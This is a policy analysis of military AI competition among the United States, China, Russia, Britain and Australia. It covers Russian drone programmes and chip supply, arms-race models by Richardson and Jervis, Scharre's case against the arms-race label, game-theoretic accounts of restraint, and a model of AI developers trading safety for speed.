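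The data may prove more valuable than the software. According to TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs*, Svod stores everything it receives and produces, and the military can use this data to train AI. Since mid-2025 the ministry has also been building a database of drone strike videos, each linked to the pilot's personal number. The database gives developers footage of real targets and the result of each attack, and lets instructors see which pilots are improving.

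### Rubikon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

Belousov formed the Rubikon centre in August 2024 to bring drone research, purchasing, training and combat into one organisation. Rubikon absorbed experienced volunteer units, and its crews both fight and teach. Ukrainian units noticed when Rubikon arrived in their sector, because its pilots attacked the antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes that Ukraine's drones depended on.

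The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) puts Rubicon's strength at 1,450 people in 2025 and roughly 5,000 in 2026. The growth has lowered the quality of recruits and strained support at the front.

The Unmanned Systems Forces are meant to spread this expertise across the military. Belousov announced the new branch in December 2024, and Ishtuganov declared it officially established on 12 November 2025. Colonel General Denis Lyamin has commanded it since 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), drawing on an outside analyst, lists eight brigades, six serving with the groupings and two in reserve.

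Only Ukrainian estimates of the branch's size are available. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026) reports 101,000 people in April 2026 and a target of 165,500 by the end of the year. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* adds a target of almost 210,000 by 2030. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who released these numbers, has good intelligence on Russian units but also an interest in showing allies how large the threat is. If his April figure is right, Rubikon makes up about 5 per cent of the branch.

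Training is uneven. Volunteer schools such as Project Archangel run two- to three-month drone courses and teach Glaz/Groza in ten days, but some contract soldiers go to the front after three weeks of training in total.

### Chips, specialists and computing power

Russia cannot make the advanced chips that its AI needs. Bondar examined a Ukrainian database of parts recovered from Russian drones and picked out 705 that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total. Many of these parts are ordinary commercial electronics, and a processor that could run AI may be doing something simpler, so the database is better evidence that Russia depends on foreign parts than that its drones are autonomous.

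Specialists and many foreign technology companies left Russia after the 2022 invasion. The government wants 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, but new graduates will not quickly replace experienced researchers. The government also plans to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second). At the precision common in AI training, about a thousand Nvidia H100 processors could reach 1 exaflop. The largest American AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of comparable chips.

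These shortages prevent Russia from competing with the best American and Chinese models, but they matter much less for drones. A neural network that can track a truck is small enough to train on a modest number of processors and run on one cheap module. For larger tasks, Russian developers adapt models released abroad, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Help from China, Iran and North Korea

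China's main contribution is access to restricted Western chips. Chinese firms made few of the recovered AI parts, but China and Hong Kong became the main route by which these chips reach Russia. Huawei has partnered with Russian universities and companies on cloud computing, and in February 2024 Russian and Chinese officials discussed doctrine for military AI. What the two militaries share in practice is not public, but Russian combat footage would be valuable to the PLA.

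India also helps fill the gap, though mainly through trade. Reports in 2024 ranked it second to China as a supplier of restricted technology to Russia, including advanced servers with Nvidia chips.

Iran gave Russia the Shahed design and the expertise to manufacture it. Russian engineers then improved its navigation and resistance to jamming, and added computer vision to some versions. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI in 2025. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Russian-built Geran-2s against the United Arab Emirates in 2026, which suggests that Russia now also supplies drones to Iran.

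*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a knowledge-exchange network among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already operational. North Korea is best known for supplying Russia with shells and soldiers, which ease shortages of firepower and manpower but not of chips. In return, North Korean troops have gained experience of drone warfare. There is little evidence that North Korea has helped Russia with AI.

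### Is Russia a marginal AI power?

In an interview by Sotak (2026), *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*, Shcherbinin argues that AI has already become a factor in military superiority. Russia is a marginal AI power in research, computing power and commercial models, and its national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders. The case for Russia as a military AI power is that war rewards a different skill, finding out quickly what works and producing it in large quantities.

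The Molniya and V2U drones show that a country can field useful AI for image recognition without inventing any of the underlying models. Russian assessments place visual and audio processing at readiness levels 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale that runs from basic research to proven use.

Combat experience has improved Russian AI much less in language processing and planning. The same assessments place Russian language processing at levels 1 to 3. A model does not learn to weigh the options in a campaign from strike videos, and the Soviet-era institutes that build command systems still gather users' requirements on paper questionnaires. Experience also gives Russia no advantage over Ukraine, which has just as much of it. In early 2025 Russian military scholars judged their country's drone-management software to be one and a half to two years behind Ukraine's.

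Some of Russia's experience in Ukraine may not transfer to other wars. A model trained on vehicles in Ukrainian fields would need new data to find ships in the Baltic or the Pacific. The habits of rapid testing and mass production should transfer better. Russia's place in AI research is a poor guide to how it would perform in a land war in Europe.

### How far each use has gone

| Use | Furthest step with good evidence | What is still missing |
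|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data and proposing targets | Fielding in units | How much of Glaz/Groza and Svod is AI, and how accurate it is |
| Autonomy in uncrewed systems | Fielding in units, mostly as terminal guidance | Success rates, and the number of V2Us |
| Planning and command | Experiment | A known AI planning tool that commanders rely on |
| Logistics, maintenance and office work | Stated policy | Named tools, contracts and numbers of users |

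Drones have reached the fifth step, with their own branch, brigades and courses. Deputy Defence Minister Viktor Goremykin says that all the army's combined-arms formations now have drone units, according to RT's *Минобороны* (2026). The AI inside the drones has not reached that step. Most of the new units could still fight without their image-recognition software, although they would lose more drones to jamming.

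## Whether the competition is an arms race

All five states are putting AI into their forces at the same time. They may be modernising in parallel, as armies did when they all adopted lorries and radios. In an arms race, by contrast, rivals expand or improve their forces in response to each other. Restraint by one side can therefore slow an arms race, but it does little to slow states that would have bought the same equipment anyway.

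### Adoption and commercial competition

Militaries can also compete over adoption, meaning how quickly they learn to use a technology that all of them can obtain. A force could pull ahead by retraining its staff and reorganising its units, without buying more weapons.

The commercial AI race is a contest among companies for customers, investors and the best models. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, divides the wider AI race into three: building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding uses for it. A country can be far behind in the first and still do well in the third, as Russia has with image recognition on cheap drones. Commercial progress gives militaries better tools, but the release of a new chatbot does not add to any country's arsenal.

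Some critics reject the word "race" altogether. Lawfare objects that the word makes readers imagine a finish line. This is a fair complaint about the metaphor, but scholars have long used "arms race" for rivalries with no clear start or end.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began working on the mathematics of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race is still the standard one. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as two equations:

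dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of arms of country A, y is that of country B, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level is changing. Three things affect that rate:

- **Reaction (ky).** The more arms B has, the faster A arms. The number k measures how strongly A reacts.
- **Fatigue (−ax).** A's existing arms cost money and effort, which slows further growth.
- **Grievance (g).** This is a constant push to arm, whatever B has. Richardson had hostility in mind, but lobbying by arms makers would have the same effect in the equation.

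The corresponding coefficients for B are l, b and h. Suppose that a, b, g and h all equal 1 and that the two countries react equally strongly, so k = l. Arms stop growing when the three terms add up to zero, which happens when each side's level is 1/(1 − k).

| k and l | ab | kl | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 10 |
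| 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 | None: both grow without limit |

In the second row, each side has 2 units. The rival's arms push each side up by 0.5 × 2 = 1, grievance adds 1 more, and fatigue subtracts 2. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the final level five times as high, because each side's increase prompts a further increase by the other. A steady level exists only while fatigue outweighs mutual reaction (ab is greater than kl).

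Delay makes it harder to keep arms levels steady. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) covers a version of the model in which each side acts on earlier arms levels, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction all take time. By the paper's formula, the balance in the second row is stable only if the delay is under about 1.05 units of time, and the balance in the third row only if it is under about 0.83. With a longer delay, arms levels swing up and down instead of settling. The numbers are illustrative, but drone buyers face the same problem, because a rival may be flying a different drone by the time a budget pays for a response to the earlier one.

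A steady level of arms, which is what Richardson meant by stability, does not guarantee peace. Smith points out that it is different from strategic stability, and that a runaway build-up could end in bankruptcy instead of war.

### Why a build-up is not enough

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its accelerating growth as support for the model. But spending can also accelerate for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country.

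In the example above, two countries that react to each other with k = l = 0.5 settle at 2. Countries that ignore each other also settle at 2 if their domestic pressure to arm is twice as strong (g = h = 2). An observer who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart. But if B gave up all its arms, A would fall back to 1 in the first case and stay at 2 in the second.

Governments rarely run that experiment. Later researchers have instead looked for reactions in decades of spending data, and Smith concludes that they found little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Military AI has a much shorter history and far worse spending data, so a statistical test isn't possible. The available evidence is what governments say they are responding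 to, when they act, and whether their purchases make sense only against a particular rival.

### Signs of reaction in the record

In 2014 the Pentagon announced that it was looking for a "Third Offset". The first offset had used nuclear weapons to make up for larger Soviet forces, and the second had used precision-guided weapons and stealth. The third was meant to use autonomy, AI and other new technology to restore an American lead over China and Russia, which had built precision missiles of their own. Robert Work, who later set up Project Maven, led the effort.

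China's national AI plan and Xi's call for faster military intelligentisation both followed in 2017. The timing is consistent with a response to the Third Offset, but also with a response to progress in AI itself. In 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at Go, a game with great prestige in China. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through technological innovation. The accusation shows that Beijing was watching American programmes, but it might have made the same accusation even if it wanted the technology for other reasons.

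Chinese purchasing is better evidence of an arms race. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026, reports Probasco's finding that the PLA was trying to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American programme that links sensors and weapons around the world. That could be ordinary modernisation, but the PLA's requests for software to recognise submarines and track satellites are hard to explain unless it had an American opponent in mind.

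Replicator is the clearest American case. Hicks presented it in 2023 as a way to overcome China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Defense One (2026) calls it a "strategic counter to China", and Breaking Defense notes that the Pentagon wanted the drones particularly for the Pacific.

Pentagon officials concluded from the Beijing parade of September 2025 that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's, three US officials told The New York Times. They pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril began producing its Fury aircraft in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule, and one defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

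However, the parade cannot be why the programme exists, because one of the two American prototypes had already flown and the other flew a month later. At most, the parade sped up the programme. That still counts as reaction, because Richardson's k affects the speed of a build-up, but the effect is small. The officials who described it also spoke anonymously and wanted to promote the programme.

The evidence that Russia is in an arms race is mostly rhetorical. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", but this does not show that Russia developed any weapon in response to an American one. Russian planners set a target of making 30 per cent of combat power autonomous by 2025, according to The New York Times. They set it in 2014, the same year the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, so it is unlikely to have been a considered response to that announcement.

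Recent American policy is hard to explain as a reaction to China alone. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy moved China from the "pacing challenge" to second priority, behind defence of the homeland and the Western Hemisphere. Yet the Pentagon's request for drones grew sharply that year, to its largest ever.

### Other reasons to arm

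The war in Ukraine is the strongest rival explanation. Bego considers it a major reason for the renewed interest in military technology, because it showed how useful cheap drones and commercial services such as Starlink are in battle. A state with no particular enemy could have drawn the same lesson. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives both reasons. It cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and criticises the American military for applying the lessons of modern battlefields slowly and incompletely.

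Private investment also drives the competition. By one estimate that Bego cites, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Private investment in defence as a whole passed $48 billion that year. Investors expect governments to buy what these companies make, which gives the companies a strong incentive to persuade governments to do so.

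Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the Pentagon, cited the Chinese threat when they pressed for a larger AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The lobbying may not have caused the increase, since officials had their own reasons to want more. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that people who declare an arms race usually want to increase spending, criticise those in power, or prompt action to reduce risks.

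Cheap commercial technology also makes it less expensive to compete. In the model, this would reduce the parameter *a*, because each unit of capability strains the budget less, and arms would increase even if hostility stayed the same. Both Russia, with its cheap drones, and the PLA, with its language models, benefit from this.

China also has domestic motives. The PLA hopes that decision-support software will make up for weak officers, a problem it would have even if the United States had no military AI.

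Rivalry often works together with other causes, such as the war in Ukraine and the technology itself. These two probably account for most of the general rise in interest in military AI, while rivalry has more influence on which systems each state buys and how quickly. For example, governments learned from the war that drones are useful, but the distances of the Pacific and the growth of the Chinese navy explain much better why Australia chose to buy large undersea vehicles that can carry sea mines.

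### Scharre's case against the label

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, makes the best-known argument that there is no AI arms race. It has four premises:

1. In an arms race, two or more rivals increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Scharre takes this definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace.
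2. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25 per cent.
3. Military AI is too small to produce such growth. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the total.
4. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses throughout the economy. Most private investment in it does not go into weapons.

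Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, because their forces are roughly comparable and each plans with the other in mind. He maintained his conclusion in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, where he said AI made up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition".

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which defines an arms race more narrowly than usual. States can race to improve weapons without increasing their total budgets, by moving money from one kind of weapon to another. Smith allows for races in quality, such as the accuracy of missiles, and for races between different things, such as castle walls and siege equipment. If the United States bought fewer tanks to pay for drones because China was buying drones, most people would call that an arms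 race in drones, but it would not count as one under Wallace's test.

The third premise has a related weakness, which is that software is cheap compared with ships, so its share of the budget can understate its military importance. Maven's contract ceiling is about 0.1 per cent of the US defence budget, yet American forces relied on the system in a major war.

Scharre's fourth premise is sound for AI in general. Horowitz makes the same point in The New York Times, noting that nobody talks about "an electricity arms race". But the premise does not apply to the weapons that militaries put AI in. Engines are also a general-purpose technology, yet Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914. The term "arms race" therefore fits particular weapons, such as uncrewed combat aircraft, better than it fits AI as a whole.

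### Does the 2027 request change the argument?

The Pentagon's request for 2027 would weaken the third premise considerably if Congress funded it. The request includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", or 6.8 per cent of the $1.5 trillion total, but much of that money would buy aircraft, boats, counter-drone defences and supplies. Computing infrastructure, coordination software, AI-enabled deterrence and the pace-setting projects account for about $53 billion, or 3.6 per cent of the total. That is five times the share Scharre cited for 2020, although the two counts cover different things.

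The most quoted figure, a proposed rise of roughly 240-fold in DAWG's budget, overstates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines all of the department's work on uncrewed systems, much of which other offices paid for before. ExecutiveGov reports that the request for drones and counter-drone technology is about three times the 2026 level. Tripling in a year is still extraordinary by Wallace's standard, at least for this category. The total request is also 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government.

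Congress looks set to approve much less. In October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). But Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, says a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thinks Congress has run out of time to pass a reconciliation bill and expects the final total to be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The 2026 budget was already about $1.06 trillion, so the real increase would probably fall below Wallace's 10 per cent.

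*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. That $3 billion is three times what the House committee offered, but less than 6 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The bill may also fund uncrewed systems under other headings.

Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on at least two sides. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, which is fast but below his threshold. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for AI, because the public figures for the five states measure different things.

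| State | Total military spending in 2025 | A public figure for AI or uncrewed systems | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | $102.5 billion requested for 2027 | Includes much besides AI, and Congress has not approved it |
| China | about $336 billion | $535.5 million in AI-related contracts, 2023–2024 | Leaves out secret contracts and those with no published price |
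| Russia | about $190 billion | None | The government keeps most of its defence budget secret |
| Britain | $89 billion | £4 billion for autonomy | A multi-year plan that covers more than AI |
| Australia | $35.3 billion | Up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare | Spread over ten years and limited to one kind of warfare |

The New York Times reports that some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States does. The contract notices can neither confirm nor rule this out.

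Scharre is therefore still right by the definition he chose. By the broader definition, in which rivals improve their forces in response to each other, the United States and China are in an arms race over uncrewed combat systems and the networks that find targets for them. The evidence that the United States is reacting to China is fairly strong. It is somewhat weaker for China's reaction to the United States, because the PLA explains so little. Most other military AI, such as chatbots for office work and software that predicts when engines will fail, is part of the contest over adoption.

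### Chip controls as a way to slow a rival

American export controls on advanced chips are meant to hold back China's capability without adding to America's own. In Richardson's terms, the United States is trying to raise b, the burden that each unit of capability places on China. The controls may also raise h, China's grievance, and China has responded by putting more effort into making its own chips.

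Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* quotes Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, as saying that the chip controls have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. But Washington has applied them inconsistently. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, which is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to slow a military rival. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) blames the technology industry's political power for undermining both the chip controls and the sanctions on Russia.

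A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes a gap that had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

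The effect on the PLA is likely to be indirect. A military unit would hesitate to run secret work in a foreign data centre, but it can download the models that Chinese companies train there. If those companies release new models half as often, the PLA's planning and cyber tools will improve more slowly.

Drones depend much less on advanced chips than large AI models do, and Russia still gets the small processors its drones need despite sanctions. There is little public evidence that export controls on chips have delayed any particular Chinese weapon. The controls are probably most useful against systems that need large models, and least useful against the cheap autonomous weapons that have mattered most in Ukraine.

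### Russia, Britain and Australia

Russia is racing mainly against Ukraine. Each side can see the other's changes, such as new jammers or fibre-optic drones, within weeks and must respond or lose drones and soldiers. This is the clearest case of action and reaction in military AI, far clearer than anything between Washington and Beijing. Russia follows the United States in research, but it may be prompting an American reaction in production, since US officials told The New York Times that they thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones.

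Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. Suppose each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, and the other values remain 1. Any two alone would each settle at an arms level of 2.5. With all three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which is more than fatigue can offset, so their arms grow without limit.

China and Russia are partners, however, and neither appears to be building military AI mainly against the other. If both react only to the United States, and the United States reacts to both, the same numbers give a steady level of about 7.9 for the United States and 5.7 for each of the others. The American level is higher because the United States has two rivals, which is another reason not to judge the competition from American spending alone.

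Britain is reacting to Russia, but in AI it mostly follows other countries and buys from them, although British companies supply some specialised products, such as software for underwater communication. Bego argues that high defence spending gives smaller powers a chance to develop such specialities, especially if buyers come to value cheap, practical uses of AI over the most advanced models.

Australia is closer to being a supplier, since its allies could buy the undersea payloads it develops under AUKUS. It is reacting to China, its main reason for wanting uncrewed systems, but on too small a scale to drive Chinese planning by itself. Beijing is more likely to respond to the combined forces of the three AUKUS states, which can be treated as a single competitor, as Richardson treated each of the European alliances before 1914.

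## The security dilemma and how AI changes it

Australia is buying undersea vehicles because the Chinese navy is growing, and Beijing may in turn arm against the combined AUKUS forces, even if neither side wants a war. The political scientist John Herz described this "security dilemma" in 1950. Groups that fear attack acquire power to protect themselves, which makes others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Fear alone can therefore drive an arms race, although greed can too.

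In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet large enough for that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever British ministers intended.

### Jervis's two variables

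The offence-defence balance is whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Jervis divides it into questions of cost and timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer a rival's increase with a smaller one, and the build-up slows (in Richardson's model, k and l are low). Timing matters more in a crisis, because if striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful state has a reason not to wait.

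The other variable is whether outsiders can distinguish offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to acquire weapons suited to attack. Jervis looks mainly at mobility, since forts, fixed guns and warning systems cannot take territory. Most equipment is harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield.

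Together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can probably all be fairly safe |
| **Observers can distinguish them** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparations give warning | "Doubly stable" |

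Beliefs matter as well as technology. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because governments believed that attack had a great advantage and that the next war would be short. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but only after they had rushed to mobilise.

### Three systems on Jervis's grid

A target-proposing system such as Maven belongs in the top row, because the same software can find landing ships on their way to Taiwan or missile launchers deep inside China. Which column it belongs in depends on the targets. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces in Iran used AI to prioritise targets and build strike packages. They struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to White House figures, including 2,000 command-and-control centres and 1,500 air-defence targets. Such a system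 favours the attacker against forces at known locations, which makes it doubly dangerous, but it favours the defender against a fleet that has to cross open water.

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, Nimra Javed cites the White House figures and expects AI targeting software to increase demand for weapons. A force that can find more targets wants more missiles to hit them. Its rival wants more mobile launchers and decoys, but cannot work out how many are enough without knowing how good the software is. Javed thinks states with small nuclear arsenals will feel this pressure most. The argument is plausible but untested. After the Iran war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk missile production, but Javed concedes there is no evidence that targeting software caused the higher demand.

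Where an attritable drone swarm falls on the grid depends mainly on its range. Short-range drones resemble the short-range aircraft that Jervis considered more useful for defence, since they can cover an advance but cannot reach far into enemy territory. In Ukraine, where drones threaten any vehicle that moves in the open, they have probably made it harder to take ground. Short-range swarms therefore fit the milder world at the top right of the grid. Long-range drones like the Geran-2 belong further left because they can hit cities and air bases without an army behind them. Scharre (2026) writes that affordable drones already let weaker adversaries strike the American rear. However, observers cannot rely on range alone, because a ship or a lorry can carry short-range drones close to their target.

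An undersea surveillance network looks like the safest of the three, but it could help an enemy disarm a nuclear-armed state. Fixed sensors off a country's own coast warn of approaching submarines and cannot invade anyone, which puts them in the doubly stable world. A network good enough to track submarines that carry nuclear missiles, however, threatens the forces a state relies on to retaliate if an attack destroys the rest. Jervis used anti-submarine forces as his example of the bottom-left world, in which everyone can see what the forces are for but the offence has the advantage.

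Jervis also gave two reasons why a peaceful state might want anti-submarine forces. It needs to know how easily an enemy could find its own submarines, and it has to protect shipping from submarine attack. The AUKUS sonobuoy software helps a P-8A crew find submarines faster, whether the crew is guarding a convoy or following a Chinese missile submarine. Jervis thought it would be "difficult but not impossible" to build a force that could protect shipping without threatening an enemy's missile submarines. For AUKUS, that would probably mean keeping sensors near its own ports and sea lanes and away from the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol.

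### What a software update can change

Jervis expected aggressors to give warning because buying offensive weapons takes time and is hard to hide. Software weakens that protection because it can add offensive capabilities to existing drones without any change visible in a satellite image. For example, a surveillance drone that already carries a warhead could receive a model that selects targets, or a hundred drones that have always flown separately could receive software that lets them attack together.

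Updates can also be very frequent, as the AUKUS trials of in-flight retraining showed. Hegseth's January memo, issued by the Department of War, calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". At that pace, a rival's assessment of an American system could be out of date within weeks.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same forces, disagree about who is stronger, and both expect to win.

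A software update cannot give a drone more fuel or a bigger warhead. The hardware still limits what a system can do, and it sometimes reveals how the system works, as it did when Ukrainian examiners found V2Us without modems. AI blurs the line between offence and defence most in equipment that can physically do both jobs, such as a P-8A or a Ghost Shark with interchangeable payloads. It blurs the line much less for a Bluebottle, which is slow and carries mainly sensors.

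### Two games

Game theory shows why states might deploy a system that all of them would prefer to do without. Suppose two states each decide whether to deploy a new autonomous weapon or hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| What a state and its rival do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| The state deploys alone | 4 | 3 |
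| The state holds back alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both deploy | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by deploying, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by deploying instead of 3, and if the rival deploys, it gets 2 instead of 1. Both states therefore deploy and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In this game, both sides like mutual restraint best, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will hold back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint scores an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) and deployment scores 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice if p is above 50 per cent.

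Early warning of a rival's deployment would make it less dangerous to hold back alone, because the state would have time to respond. Suppose the warning raises the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.8. In the stag hunt, restraint is then the better choice if p is above one in six, so even a rather distrustful government could choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same warning doesn't change the better choice, because 1.8 is still less than the payoff of 2 for deploying as well.

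States can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until it sees the other deploy, and deploys from then on. A state that deploys first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice if the state values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, the state gains 1 twice before the losses begin, and the threshold rises from 50 to about 71 per cent. Hidden software updates therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even between patient rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two companies racing under a shared risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities made it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace.

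### Which game are the states in?

Whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what it would do if it were certain that its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would deploy anyway, and in a stag hunt it would hold back too. Nobody can observe this directly, but some behaviour would be informative. A government in a stag hunt should slow a programme when it learns that the rival's version is smaller than it feared, accept limits on systems in which it leads, and agree to checks on itself.

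Official statements suggest that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises to "extend our lead" and to make the United States the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". Liu Guozhi hoped China would overtake the United States. But such statements are weak evidence, because a government that would happily accept mutual restraint might still want a lead if it thought restraint was impossible.

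Planners can also mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma by overlooking the best outcome, mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The public text of Hegseth's memo does not discuss mutual restraint either.

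Misjudging the rival can have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American rush to build it first could start such a race. Their judgement does not cover ordinary military AI, which the PLA is clearly trying to buy.

The game probably differs from one AI system to another. Russia and Ukraine face something close to a prisoner's dilemma over terminal guidance, since whichever side gave it up alone would lose more drones and soldiers. Competition over software that threatens a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons looks more like a stag hunt, because even a side that deployed it alone would face a frightened nuclear opponent.

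### Trading safety for speed

Competition can also affect how carefully a state builds a system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

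A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is how much capability matters. Winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is how much the teams dislike each other, so the expected gain is εse/μ. With n equally placed teams, the team wins with probability 1/n, so the cut also adds ε/n to the expected risk of disaster from its winning. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more, and more precautions when capability matters more.

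With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

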